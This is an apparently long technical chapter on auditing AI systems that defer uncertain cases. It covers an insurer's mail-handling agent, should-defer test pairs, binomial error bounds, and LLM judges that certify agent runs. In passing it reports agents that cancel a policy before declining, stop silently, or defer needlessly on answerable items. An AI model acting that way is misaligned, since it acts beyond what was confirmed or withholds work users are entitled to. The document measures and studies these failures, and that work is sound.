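A classifier with a threshold either defers or doesn't, but a model that writes its own replies can partly defer. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it avoids answering directly, including replies that give caveats or answer only part of the question. In one of their examples, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, and the prescription is per kilogram. A judge applying this definition might accept "about 50 mg, but check with your vet" as abstention, even though many owners would give the 50 mg without checking.

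The rule for "not enough information" verdicts applies here too: a reply counts as a decision if the next person or program acts on it, whatever caveats came with it. The insurer might classify responses to the letter about the two policies like this:

| Response | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Forwards the letter to staff and cancels nothing | Deferral |
| Asks the customer which policy she means and cancels nothing | Deferral |
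| Cancels the older policy and asks her to check that this is right | Decision, and an error |
| Cancels a policy, then writes that the request was unclear | Decision, and an error; also listed as acting before declining |
| Stops without doing or writing anything | Separate category |
| Returns nothing because the software crashed or ran out of time | Separate category |

A clarifying question is a proper deferral here because only the customer knows the answer. The same question is a needless deferral on the control letter, which includes the policy number, so an agent that asks about every letter doesn't improve its paired accuracy. The tester may want to report questions to customers separately from referrals to staff, because they take up different people's time.

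A run is harder to classify when the agent takes no critical action but doesn't say that it has stopped. Liu and colleagues found this in 17.8 percent of runs on should-defer items, and they count it as a failure because the user gets no information to act on. If they had counted it as a success, Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired accuracy would have risen from 59.4 to 74.7 percent, and Kimi K2.5's from 33.5 to 57.6 percent. Giving these runs half credit hardly changed the order of the models. Either convention is defensible, but a published score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one the tester used.

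Empty outputs and time-outs cause a similar problem. A crashed agent takes no wrong action, so a careless script would score the crash as a success on a should-defer item and as excessive caution on a control. Liu and colleagues left out pairs in which either run ended without a usable response. Of the 83 such runs, 77 reached the step limit, 4 produced empty outputs, and the provider refused 2. Counting them all as failures puts Opus 4.7 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 58.2 to 57.4 percent. If the insurer's software automatically sends crashed cases to staff, customers are protected, but this isn't evidence that the agent recognised a need to defer.

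With thousands of free-text replies, the tester will probably need a language model to sort them. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small one, whose verdicts matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample. Suppose a judge recognises a share $a$ of the true deferrals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other replies. If the system really defers on a share $t$ of the items, the measured rate is

$$m = a\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

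With $a = 0.88$ and $f = 0.12$, a system that defers on 90 percent of the items appears to defer on 80.4 percent, and one that defers on 10 percent appears to defer on 19.6 percent. The judge's errors make good and bad systems look more alike. The tester can recover the true rate $t$ from the measured rate $m$ with $t = (m-f)/(a-f)$, if $a$ and $f$ come from a labelled sample of similar replies.

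They may differ a lot between kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention rates near zero on one dataset and near 100 percent on another. Neither would be possible if the judge misread 12 percent of the replies everywhere, so its mistakes probably cluster in certain datasets. The insurer should estimate both shares separately for each reason to defer, and separately for controls. (Methods that give an automated judge an error guarantee of its own rely on the same kind of labelled sample.)

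### Checking that an item is undecidable

Deleting a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. The insurer might remove the policy number from a letter but overlook that the customer has only one policy, or that the letter mentions a registration plate. An agent that cancels the right policy would then fail the item even though it acted correctly.

Machcha and colleagues asked human annotators to review a sample of the questions with details removed, and the annotators judged abstaining medically appropriate in 77.55 percent of cases. A model could properly have answered the rest, so if a tester labelled the whole sample as should-defer, a system that abstained exactly when it should would score only about 78 percent. The annotators also rated how important the missing details were. Abstention was appropriate for more than 90 percent of the questions whose missing details were rated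 at least moderately important, so discarding the other questions would remove most of the mislabelled ones.

The same check shows why the share of cases that should be deferred matters when judging a model. Machcha and colleagues report that 71.43 percent of the model's abstentions were appropriate and that it abstained in 13.16 percent of the cases that called for it. They conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But if a model abstained at random on these questions, about 77.55 percent of its abstentions would be appropriate. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, where the model abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. These counts are too small to show that the model recognised which questions were undecidable.

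To check its own pairs, the insurer could proceed as follows:

1. Give each should-defer letter, with the customer's file, to two experienced members of staff who haven't seen the control. Ask them to complete the request if they can, and to explain how.
2. Drop the item if either finds a legitimate way to complete it. Two people who merely make the same guess haven't found one.
3. Ask a third person, or a language model from a different family than the agent's, to argue that the letter is decidable after all.
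4. Give the control to other staff, and confirm that they can complete it and agree on the result.
5. Compare the two halves of the set for length, format and wording, so that no accidental clue separates them.

Some labels depend on company policy, so further checking can't settle them. In one of the pairs from Liu and colleagues, the user explicitly asks to permanently delete everything in a folder. The request is clear, but they label it should-defer because a careful assistant would ask for confirmation first. They acknowledge that such labels reflect what a reasonable agent should do without further instructions, and that an organisation's rules may differ. Their instructions for generating pairs also list cases that look as if they should be deferred but don't qualify. For example, a user who overrides a default setting hasn't contradicted themselves, and an order for 200 times the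 usual quantity may still be genuine. The insurer needs a similar list, written by the people who set its cancellation rules.

### Keeping the items fresh

Once a test set is public, its items may end up in the training data of later models. For should-defer items, this can invalidate the label as well as the score. A model that has memorised the problem about the baker could supply the missing numbers from memory, making "How many rolls are left?" answerable again. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often invented missing context, but with a famous problem it can be hard to tell whether a model invented the context or recalled it.

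Some items become outdated even if they never leak. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question about current events as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. A model trained a year later may know the new answer, and the tester would wrongly penalise it for responding. Testers therefore need to relabel date-dependent items for each model.

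Generating new pairs is the most direct protection. Liu and colleagues' pipeline can produce new sandboxes and tasks on demand, so a tester can use pairs that no model has seen. The insurer could do this on a smaller scale with a few dozen letter templates, each with several details that it can remove or contradict. It could then fill in new names, policies and dates for every test. The insurer should never show the agent both halves of a pair in one session, because the agent could use the control to work out what the other half is missing.

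Changing the names and dates doesn't protect against a model that has learned the pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that their pairs could also be used to train agents when to stop. An agent trained that way might learn to look for only eight kinds of problem and miss a ninth. If a vendor trains on generated pairs, the insurer should keep at least one reason to defer, such as conflicting records, out of the training data and test on it. People should also check each new batch, since a change in the generating model can introduce new flaws.

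## Testing whether the error guarantee survives

Once its stress sets are ready, the insurer can check whether the threshold now in use stays within the error budget on, say, handwritten forms. It can also ask how often engineers would get a threshold that doesn't if they repeated the calibration on other data. Each question needs its own audit.

In the first audit, the tester freezes one threshold, runs the system on one stress set, and compares the error rate among accepted cases with the error budget $\alpha$. In the second, the tester repeats the whole calibration on many splits of the data and compares the share of runs that exceed the error budget with the failure allowance $\delta$.

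Only the second audit tests the original guarantee. That guarantee applies to the calibration procedure as a whole, so a single system may exceed its error budget because its calibration set was unlucky.

The theorem behind the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which the tester deliberately breaks by shifting the distribution. Exceeding the error budget under that shift therefore doesn't refute the theorem. The audit measures how often the system exceeds its budget and by how much.

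### One frozen threshold on one stress set

At a fixed threshold, the system either defers a form, accepts it and gets it right, or accepts it and gets it wrong. Dong and Shinnou use these three outcomes to show that, if the forms are independent draws from one source and the system accepts $k$ of them, the number of accepted errors follows a binomial distribution. The tester can therefore apply the exact binomial bound from the calibration step to the stress set, without dividing the failure allowance, because only one threshold is being tested.

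If the system makes no errors, the 95 percent upper limit $b$ on its accepted error rate solves $(1-b)^k = 0.05$. For this limit to be at most $\alpha$, the number of accepted cases must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a budget of 10 percent, this gives 28.4, so the tester needs 29 accepted cases without an error. Every error raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted cases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
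|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases needed, budget of 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 | 167 |
| Accepted cases needed, budget of 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 | 336 |

These numbers are counts of accepted cases, and a system under stress may accept very few. If it accepts 5 percent of the forms, a test with about 580 forms will yield 29 accepted ones on average, but the chance of getting at least 29 is only about 50 percent. Using about 770 forms would raise that chance to 95 percent.

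The smallest possible test is also bad for the vendor. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent on accepted cases is well within the budget, but it has only a 23 percent chance of getting all 29 accepted cases right. If the test instead has 167 accepted cases and allows 10 errors, the same system passes about 78 percent of the time.

System C, the best of the insurer's four candidates, misrouted 50 of the 550 handwritten forms it accepted. Its observed error rate is 9.1 percent, but the upper limit is 11.4 percent, so the test doesn't establish that the system meets a 10 percent error budget. It would have passed with 43 errors or fewer. If its error rate stayed at 9.1 percent, the insurer would need about 3,000 accepted forms, which means testing about 5,500 in total, to bring the upper limit down to 10 percent.

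The test doesn't show that system C exceeds the budget either. A lower limit calculated in the same way is about 7 percent. The audit should therefore allow three verdicts:

- pass, if the upper limit is within the budget;
- fail, if the lower limit is above it;
- undecided otherwise.

Systems A and D fail clearly, with lower limits above 35 percent. System B misrouted one of the 20 forms it accepted. Its observed error rate of 5 percent is lower than system C's, but with so few forms its upper limit is 21.6 percent. Abdaljalil and colleagues make the same point about low coverage with a general formula. With $k$ accepted cases, the chance that the observed rate differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. For 20 accepted cases and a difference of 10 percentage points, this limit is above 1, which is true of any probability and therefore uninformative.

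The binomial calculation is invalid if the tester moves the threshold after seeing the results, or if the cases are not independent, such as five blurred copies of one letter or an agent's repeated attempts at one task. A pass applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled.

An insurer with several stress sets might require the system to pass all of them. The insurer can then use the ordinary 95 percent limit for each set. If the system's true error rate is over budget on one set, the system has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that set, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

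### Passing with nothing accepted

If a system passes only because it defers every form, the pass is *vacuous*. Dong and Shinnou prevent this by setting the upper limit to 100 percent when the system accepts no cases, since the data then cannot rule out any error rate.

The second audit is easier to pass vacuously. Zhou and Wang record a budget violation only if the system accepted at least one case. Dong and Shinnou's theorem likewise counts a calibration that returns no threshold as a success. Both definitions are logically sound, but under them a procedure can have an excellent record while almost never producing a usable threshold.

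Dong and Shinnou calibrated language models on 100 random splits of question-answering data, with a 5 percent limit on the error rate. For Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions, 86 splits produced no threshold with the exact bound. In the other 14, the average error rate on accepted test questions was 5.5 percent. For Vicuna-7B on trivia questions, only one split produced a threshold, and its test error rate was 5.7 percent. The violation rate for Vicuna-7B was therefore 1 percent of all splits, but 100 percent of the splits that produced a threshold.

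The theorem limits the first of these rates. An insurer that has just received a threshold cares more about the second, so the audit should report both, along with the number of splits that produced no threshold.

Requiring a minimum coverage is a more direct remedy. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, certify a threshold only if they can establish both that the error rate among accepted cases is low enough and that the threshold decides a required share of cases under a specified kind of shift. In a comparison of several methods across 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact change in the mix of inputs issued certificates in 583 settings, and a version that had to estimate the change did so in 8. Neither recorded any violations. A third method, designed for worst-case shifts, issued no certificates, so no violations were possible.

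Liu and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for a refusal. Either the data can't confirm that any threshold decides enough cases, or some thresholds do but none meets the error limit. An insurer that gets the first result should start by collecting more unlabelled forms, and one that gets the second should collect more labelled forms. More data won't help if no threshold can meet both requirements.

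The insurer might require its system to decide at least half of the handwritten forms. This is possible in principle, since the minimum deferral rate is 33.3 percent. System C accepted 550 of 1,000 forms. The exact binomial method gives a 95 percent lower limit of 52 percent on its coverage, so it meets the requirement. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* uses the same method to guarantee minimum coverage.

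### Ruling out every threshold

The vendor of a failed system may reply that the insurer used the wrong threshold. Testing another threshold doesn't settle this, because the vendor can always propose one more. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) studies how to refute the claim that at least one rule on a list meets both the error budget and the coverage requirement.

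Both parties must agree on the list before the audit. Suppose system A's vendor claims that one of four thresholds lets the system decide at least half of the handwritten forms with at most 10 percent errors. The insurer draws 1,000 new forms and gets these invented results:

| Threshold | Forms accepted | Wrong among them | Upper limit on coverage | Lower limit on accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
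| 0.6 | 900 | 340 | 92% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 170 | 73% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 520 | 80 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 380 | 25 | 41% | 4% |

Each limit has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. The system makes too many errors at the first three thresholds and decides too few forms at the last one. The insurer can reject the claim with 95 percent confidence.

The insurer doesn't have to divide the failure allowance by four. If the vendor's claim is true, some threshold on the list meets both requirements. The insurer wrongly rejects the claim only if one of the two limits for that threshold is wrong, and the probability of this is at most 5 percent however long the list is. Certifying a threshold is different because each bad threshold on the list has its own chance of passing by luck.

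A long list still has a price, because the insurer may need more data to rule out every rule on it. Some systems accept several separate ranges of scores instead of everything above one threshold. For rules with up to $K$ such ranges, Cieślak and Czyżewski show that the number of cases needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the required coverage and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the rules miss the error budget. A high coverage requirement makes the vendor's claim easier to refute because it leaves fewer deferred cases among which a rule could hide errors. In a simulation with four ranges, the cost attributable to the list was 4.4 times smaller at 90 percent required coverage than at 50 percent.

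Cieślak and Czyżewski also explain that a tester shouldn't trust the rule that looks best on the stress set, because when many rules are compared, the best result is usually partly luck. If one threshold on the list had met both limits in the observed counts, the insurer would need new forms to confirm that it works.

### Repeating the calibration on many splits

Zhou and Wang carried out the second audit on simulated data and on two kinds of detector. One listens for faults in machines, and the other distinguishes real photographs from AI-generated images. They used a failure allowance of 10 percent throughout, and their method has five steps:

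1. Freeze the detector, and save its score and the true answer for every item.
2. Split the items at random into a calibration part and a test part.
3. Choose a threshold with each of four rules. One uses only the observed error rate. The others use upper limits based on Hoeffding's inequality, the exact binomial distribution, or a method that treats the evidence as a sequence of bets.
4. Apply each threshold to the test part, and record the coverage and whether the accepted error rate exceeds the budget.
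5. Repeat the random splits many times, then do the same with splits that withhold whole groups from calibration.

The random splits are a *negative control*, a version of the test in which exchangeability holds, so the certified rules should rarely fail. If they fail often, there is a mistake in the bound, the code or the way the audit counts violations. When the random and grouped splits use the same data and code, the tester can attribute a higher violation rate on the grouped splits to the withheld groups.

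In the first simulation, each trial had 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate alone led to error rates above the 5 percent limit in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on the base error rate. These thresholds had no guarantee, so the failures don't contradict any theorem, but they show that it is misleading to say such a system keeps its error rate below 5 percent.

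The certified rules had no violations in the same trials, but this is weak evidence that they work, because at that budget they accepted less than 1 percent of cases on average. When the base error rate and the budget were both 10 percent, the exact binomial rule accepted 54.5 percent of cases and still had no violations in 100 trials, which is much better evidence that it works.

A second simulation had six groups with different base error rates and score distributions. In the grouped splits, Zhou and Wang calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the violation rates for the exact binomial rule over 100 repetitions.

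| Error budget | Random splits | Withheld groups | 95% interval for withheld groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 6–19% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 19–37% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 21–40% |

The betting rule had violation rates of at most 1 percent on random splits and of 9, 16 and 29 percent on withheld groups. Across both certified rules, the violation rates on withheld groups ranged from 9 to 30 percent. Not all of these rates are clearly above the allowed 10 percent. The intervals for the exact rule at a 5 percent budget and for 16 violations in 100 trials both include 10 percent. The evidence is much stronger for the rates of 27 percent and above.

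Coverage hardly changed. With a 10 percent budget, the exact rule accepted 64 percent of cases on random splits and 62 percent on withheld groups. The systems exceeded the budget far more often on withheld groups but deferred only slightly more often, which is the kind of failure a stress test should detect.

To decide how many repetitions to run, the tester can use the earlier table of accepted cases, with splits in place of cases and violations in place of errors. With 100 splits, the tester can establish that the violation rate is below 10 percent if there are at most 4 violations. With 50 splits, there can be at most one. The result applies only to splits of this dataset, and running more of them wouldn't show what happens with another dataset or other groups.

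### When the negative control fails

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit with three small language models and 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set an error budget of 10 percent, allowed a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, and split the questions in half at random 500 times. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the budget in 9 to 11 percent of the splits, depending on the model. This was about twice the allowed rate, even though the random splits introduced no distribution shift.

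Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which makes the bound loose. This explanation is unconvincing because the exact binomial bound holds for any sample size. A small sample makes the bound more conservative, which should lead to fewer violations.

Two features of their audit are more likely causes. Their method tries 100 candidate thresholds and gives each one the full failure allowance, which makes it more likely that at least one bad threshold passes. They also count a violation whenever the observed error rate in the test half exceeds 10 percent. With a few hundred accepted questions, that can happen by chance even when the true rate is below 10 percent. Zhou and Wang largely avoided both problems by dividing the allowance among their thresholds and, in the simulations with one population, testing on 5,000 cases.

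When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the violation rate rose to as much as 47 percent. Part of that rate was probably present before the shift, but without the random splits, a reader might attribute all of it to the shift.

Dong and Shinnou's experiments have a similar weakness. Their theorem doesn't cover the algorithm in their paper. The theorem divides the failure allowance among the thresholds, but the algorithm gives each threshold the full allowance and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes, without stopping at the first failure.

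They also report the average test error rate instead of the share of splits over budget, so their results don't show how often the guarantee fails. For Qwen2.5-7B on commonsense questions, with a 10 percent budget, the average was 9.2 percent and the standard deviation was 0.7 points. If the results follow a normal curve, about one split in eight was over budget, even though the average was below it.

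### Which groups the test withheld

Zhou and Wang's image data included images from seven AI generators. In the grouped splits, they calibrated on real photographs and images from four generators, then tested on real photographs and images from the other three. The exact binomial rule exceeded its budget in 2 percent of runs with a 10 percent budget and in 6 percent with a 20 percent budget. Both rates are within the failure allowance, but they are not enough to show that new generators were no problem.

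The result depended almost entirely on which generators Zhou and Wang had held out. VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the hardest for the detector. In 100 grouped runs with a 20 percent budget, the violation rates were:

| Hardest generators in the test set | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| None or one | 0% |
| Two | 21% |
| All three | 100% |

Only one of the 35 ways to hold out three of the seven generators includes all three hard ones. If Zhou and Wang chose at random, the 100 percent figure probably comes from about three runs. The pattern is still convincing because it agrees with the error rates for individual generators. At one pooled threshold, the share of fakes among accepted images was at most 2 percent for BigGAN and GLIDE, but between 23 and 30 percent for Midjourney and VQDM.

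The machine sounds show the same pattern. Violations of a 40 percent budget came almost entirely from valves, the hardest machine type for the detector. With one of the confidence scores, the exact rule went over budget in 63 percent of the runs that had valves in the test set and in none of the runs without them.

The overall violation rate across grouped splits therefore depends on how often the hard groups end up in the test set. If 6 percent of the insurer's grouped runs exceeded the budget, every broker could be causing an occasional problem, or one broker could be causing a problem every time it is in the test set. The insurer needs a result for each broker to tell the difference.

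### Why the choice of bound matters

In Zhou and Wang's example of 200 calibration cases, with every score a candidate threshold, Hoeffding's bound needed far more data than the exact one. Each threshold gets an allowance of $\delta' = 0.10/200 = 0.0005$. If none of the accepted cases is wrong, the number that each bound needs to certify a budget of $\alpha$ is:

$$k_{\text{exact}} \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}, \qquad k_{\text{Hoeffding}} \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\alpha^2}.$$

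Raising the allowed error rate from 5 to 10 percent lowers the number of cases needed to 73 with the exact binomial bound and about 380 with Hoeffding's. The 200 available cases are still too few for Hoeffding's bound.

Hoeffding's bound is so much looser because it has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, however much the loss varies. A right-or-wrong outcome varies most when the error rate is 50 percent, and Hoeffding's bound always allows for that much variation. The exact bound accounts for the outcome varying much less when errors are rare. When there are no errors, its margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, while Hoeffding's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

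Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, found a similar difference on a small collection of user requests that a model had to classify. With a 10 percent budget, the procedure certified coverage of 3.4 percent using Hoeffding's bound and 18.5 percent using the betting bound.

The exact binomial bound is usually the best choice when each decision is either right or wrong, though Zhou and Wang's betting rule did almost as well in that case. The betting bound is more useful when outputs can be partly right.

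A tighter bound doesn't protect against distribution shift. On withheld groups, Zhou and Wang's exact rule exceeded the error limit more often than the betting rule, perhaps because its thresholds left a smaller safety margin. A procedure with Hoeffding's bound may look safer only because it accepts so few inputs, so the tester should compare both violation rates and coverage.

### A threshold strict enough for every group

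As a remedy for the withheld groups, Zhou and Wang tried calculating a separate threshold for each calibration group, dividing the failure allowance among the groups, and applying the strictest threshold to every input. This prevents low error rates in easy groups from masking a high error rate in a hard one during calibration.

In the six-group simulation with a 10 percent budget, the remedy reduced the exact rule's violation rate from 27 to 1 percent, but average coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.02. At that average, at most one run in five could have accepted more than 10 percent of cases, so much of the improvement came from accepting very few cases. The result was more useful with a 20 percent budget, where violations fell from 30 to 7 percent and coverage from 0.90 to 0.28.

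The loss was so large partly because each group had only 200 calibration cases. With the allowance divided among three groups and 200 candidate thresholds, the exact bound needs 83 error-free accepted cases in every group to certify a 10 percent budget. The hardest group will rarely have that many. The guarantee also doesn't cover new groups, which may be harder than any in the calibration data.

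The remedy didn't work for thresholds chosen from observed error rates alone. Applying the strictest of these thresholds still led to violations in 22 percent of the runs with a 10 percent budget.

Salem and colleagues also set thresholds by group, dividing the science questions by difficulty, but lost much less coverage. For Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 85 to 48 percent. There were no violations in 500 random splits, though the true violation rate could still be about 0.6 percent. However, their system had calibration data for every group, while Zhou and Wang's had to handle groups that were absent from its calibration data. Another option after a failure is to reweight the calibration data or adjust the threshold during use.

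Small groups limit what any such method can do. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. That cutoff is just above the 29 error-free cases needed for a 10 percent error budget at 95 percent confidence. But dividing the failure allowance among five groups raises the requirement to 44, so a group of 30 could never get its own certificate.

### A large shift doesn't always do much damage

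*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows why the insurer could go wrong by repeating the audit only when it measures a large change in its mail. Lee took eight classification tasks, such as predicting payment terms or shipping conditions, from the same set of supply-chain records. The models learned from records made before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on records from February to July 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and tested them on later ones.

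The study measures how often prediction sets contain the true answer, which should be 90 percent of the time, not the error rate on accepted inputs. All eight tasks covered the same change in time, but the share of sets containing the true answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift had almost no relation to the drop.

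Lee found a better warning sign in how heavily a model relies on a single input. The worst failures occurred where this reliance was heavy, especially on document numbers, which had almost no values in common between the old and new records. Across 16 tasks from nine sources, the rank correlation between reliance on one input and the size of the drop was 0.85. But the relation was much weaker for other types of model, and one of the eight supply-chain tasks had a high reliance score and almost no drop. The insurer therefore can't use this check in place of the test, but could use it to choose what to test. For example, if the insurer's software depends heavily on broker codes, it could withhold one broker's records.

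Lee also ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison across time with records from 2018 and 2019. The drops were 6 to 143 times smaller than during the pandemic. Unlike a random split, the placebo test shows how large a drop occurs in an ordinary year. An insurer that tests its software on mail from after a product launch should run the same comparison on two ordinary periods, so that it doesn't mistake routine drift for an effect of the launch.

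### What the audit report must state

Zhou and Wang recommend that anyone who reports an error guarantee name the bound, the failure allowance and the way they split the data. They also ask for violation rates with binomial intervals, results from random splits, and the saved scores, so that others can repeat the audit. A complete report should include the following:

- **The limits.** Give the error budget $\alpha$, the failure allowance $\delta$ and any minimum coverage. For the first audit, give the confidence level of the limits as well.
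- **The bound.** Name it, and say how many candidate thresholds the procedure tried and how it divided the failure allowance among them.
- **The split protocol.** Say whether the splits were random, by group or by date, which groups the test withheld, and how many repetitions there were.
- **The accepted count.** Give the number of accepted cases and the number of errors among them, not just a percentage.
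- **Runs without a threshold.** Give their number, and report the violation rate both for all runs and for those that produced a threshold.
- **Results by group.** Give the coverage, accepted count and errors for each broker, document type or other group.

The main result of the first audit can fit in a few sentences. The insurer's might read: "At its fixed threshold, system C accepted 550 of 1,000 handwritten forms and misrouted 50 of those, or 9.1 percent. The exact 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is 11.4 percent, so the test did not establish that the system meets the 10 percent budget. Results for each broker follow."

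## A worked case: automated judges of AI agents

For each request, the insurer's mail-room agent leaves a record of the instruction, its actions and what each tool returned. Someone has to spend several minutes reading that record to find out whether the agent cancelled the right policy. Gan, Liang and colleagues explain in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) that checking programs mislabel what agents do on live websites, so people who build agent tests still rely on experts to read whole records.

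A language model can read the records instead and send the ones it is unsure about to people. Such a judge is a selective system that takes a record as input and predicts whether the agent completed the task.

### Guarantees for earlier judges

Jung and colleagues built a cascade of judges that gives verdicts on pairs of texts. If new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs, the verdicts are guaranteed to agree with people at the target rate, with 90 percent probability over calibration sets. To measure confidence, they show the judge a few choices made by one annotator, have it predict the verdict on a new pair, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is low when the predictions differ.

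They also tested the cascade under a mild shift. They calibrated it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from chatbots outside that group, using 1,000 random splits. With a target of 85 percent agreement, coverage fell from 63 percent without the shift to 55 percent with it, and the cascade met its target in 91 percent of runs in both cases, as a tester would hope. But all the questions came from one collection, and two random groups of chatbots may not differ much.

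*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also judges pairs of answers, but its guarantee covers only the average error rate over calibration sets. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities. If the judge's preference depends on the order, the average moves towards one half and the system is more likely to defer. In calibration, each correct accepted judgment adds $\alpha$ points and each wrong one subtracts $1-\alpha$. The procedure keeps the most permissive threshold with a total of at least 1. With a 10 percent error limit, ten correct judgments and no errors are enough, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 29 for 95 percent confidence.

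The proof of this guarantee has a gap because it treats the calibration judgments and the new one as interchangeable even after the procedure has fitted the threshold to the calibration judgments alone. Suppose a judge is wrong 15 percent of the time and its confidence score is unrelated to its errors. The true error rate on accepted cases is then 15 percent at every threshold, over the 10 percent budget. Yet the ten most confident calibration judgments are all correct with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 20 percent, and when they are, the procedure returns a threshold.

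The scores in the experiments were much more informative. On the three main benchmarks, the average error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent with a 10 percent budget. With averages that close to the limit, many individual splits could have exceeded it. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on a random half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, so these results don't show how well the method works on data from a new source. They warn that a distribution shift could weaken the guarantee.

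*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes their later system, which is closer to judging an agent because its verdicts are right or wrong. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if still unsure, it defers. On one set of questions with a 20 percent budget, the search raised one judge's coverage from 7 to 82 percent.

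The guarantee holds with 95 percent probability for one fixed pair of thresholds, one for verdicts made without a search and one for verdicts made after a search. But the main procedure tries up to a million pairs and gives each the full 5 percent chance of failure. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that divides this 5 percent among the pairs. With a million pairs and a 10 percent error budget, dividing it raises the number of error-free accepted cases needed from 29 to 160.

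The system faced one change after calibration, when Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches for two of their question sets about three months later. The questions, answers and judge stayed the same. Only 47 and 40 percent of the distinct pages appeared in both searches, but the average error rate stayed within the budget and coverage changed by at most 6 points. The researchers say the system needs a new calibration if the task, the answering model or the judge changes.

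### Why 520 records can be worth 30

Gan and colleagues study judges that score each complete agent record by how likely the agent is to have succeeded. The system rejects records with low scores as failures, releases those with high scores as successes, and sends the rest to a person. Rejections and releases have separate error rates, and a rejection counts as an error if the agent had succeeded.

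They assembled seven corpora, or collections of records. The table describes the test part of each.

| Corpus | Records | Tasks | Successes | Correlation within tasks | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in customer service | 1,280 | 84 | 48% | 0.25 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 34% | 0.43 | 30 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 26% | 0.49 | 91 |
| Miniature web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 16% | 0.80 | 39 |
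| Miniature web tasks, strong agents | 256 | 32 | 26% | 0.81 | 38 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 45% | 0.64 | 459 |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 24% | 0.00 | 21 |

Developers usually run several agents, or one agent several times, on each task. These attempts aren't independent, because much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. If four attempts at a booking have failed, the fifth will probably fail too, so its record adds little information.

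The *effective sample size* is the number of independent records that would estimate the success rate equally well. With $n$ records, $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes on the same task, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0, every record counts fully, and if $\rho$ is 1, each task counts once. The 520 terminal records contain 40 attempts at each of 13 tasks. With a correlation of 0.43, the denominator is about 17.6, so the effective sample size is about 30.

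Running the agents more often on the same tasks would hardly help, because 13 tasks with this correlation can never provide more information than 13/0.43, or about 30, independent records. Doubling the number of tasks would double the effective sample size. An insurer with a budget of 520 test runs should therefore spread them over as many different letters as possible.

The effective sample size in the table is for the success rate, but a certificate depends on how the judge's errors cluster by task. If those errors are spread more evenly across tasks than the agents' successes are, the correction reduces the sample size too much.

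### When the standard certificate ignores tasks

The standard certificate applies the exact binomial bound as if every record were independent. Gan and colleagues tried it with 40 candidate thresholds and a failure allowance of 5 percent. On the miniature web tasks, with weak agents, a fine-tuned judge and a 20 percent budget, it let the system reject 98 percent of the records automatically.

They then checked how much the error rate at that threshold depended on the choice of tasks. In each of 3,000 draws, they picked 32 tasks at random from the 32 in the corpus, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rate. It exceeded the 20 percent budget in 17.5 percent of the draws, compared with the promised 5 percent. With a 10 percent budget, the figure was 6.9 percent. For every other combination of corpus and judge, it was at most 3.2 percent.

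The 98 percent is less impressive than it seems because only 16 percent of these records were successes. A program that rejected every record without reading it would also have met the 20 percent error budget. If the 2 percent that the system did not reject were all successes, its error rate was about 14 percent. With an effective sample size of 39, the standard error is about 6 points, so the error rate on a new batch of tasks would exceed 20 percent about 15 percent of the time.

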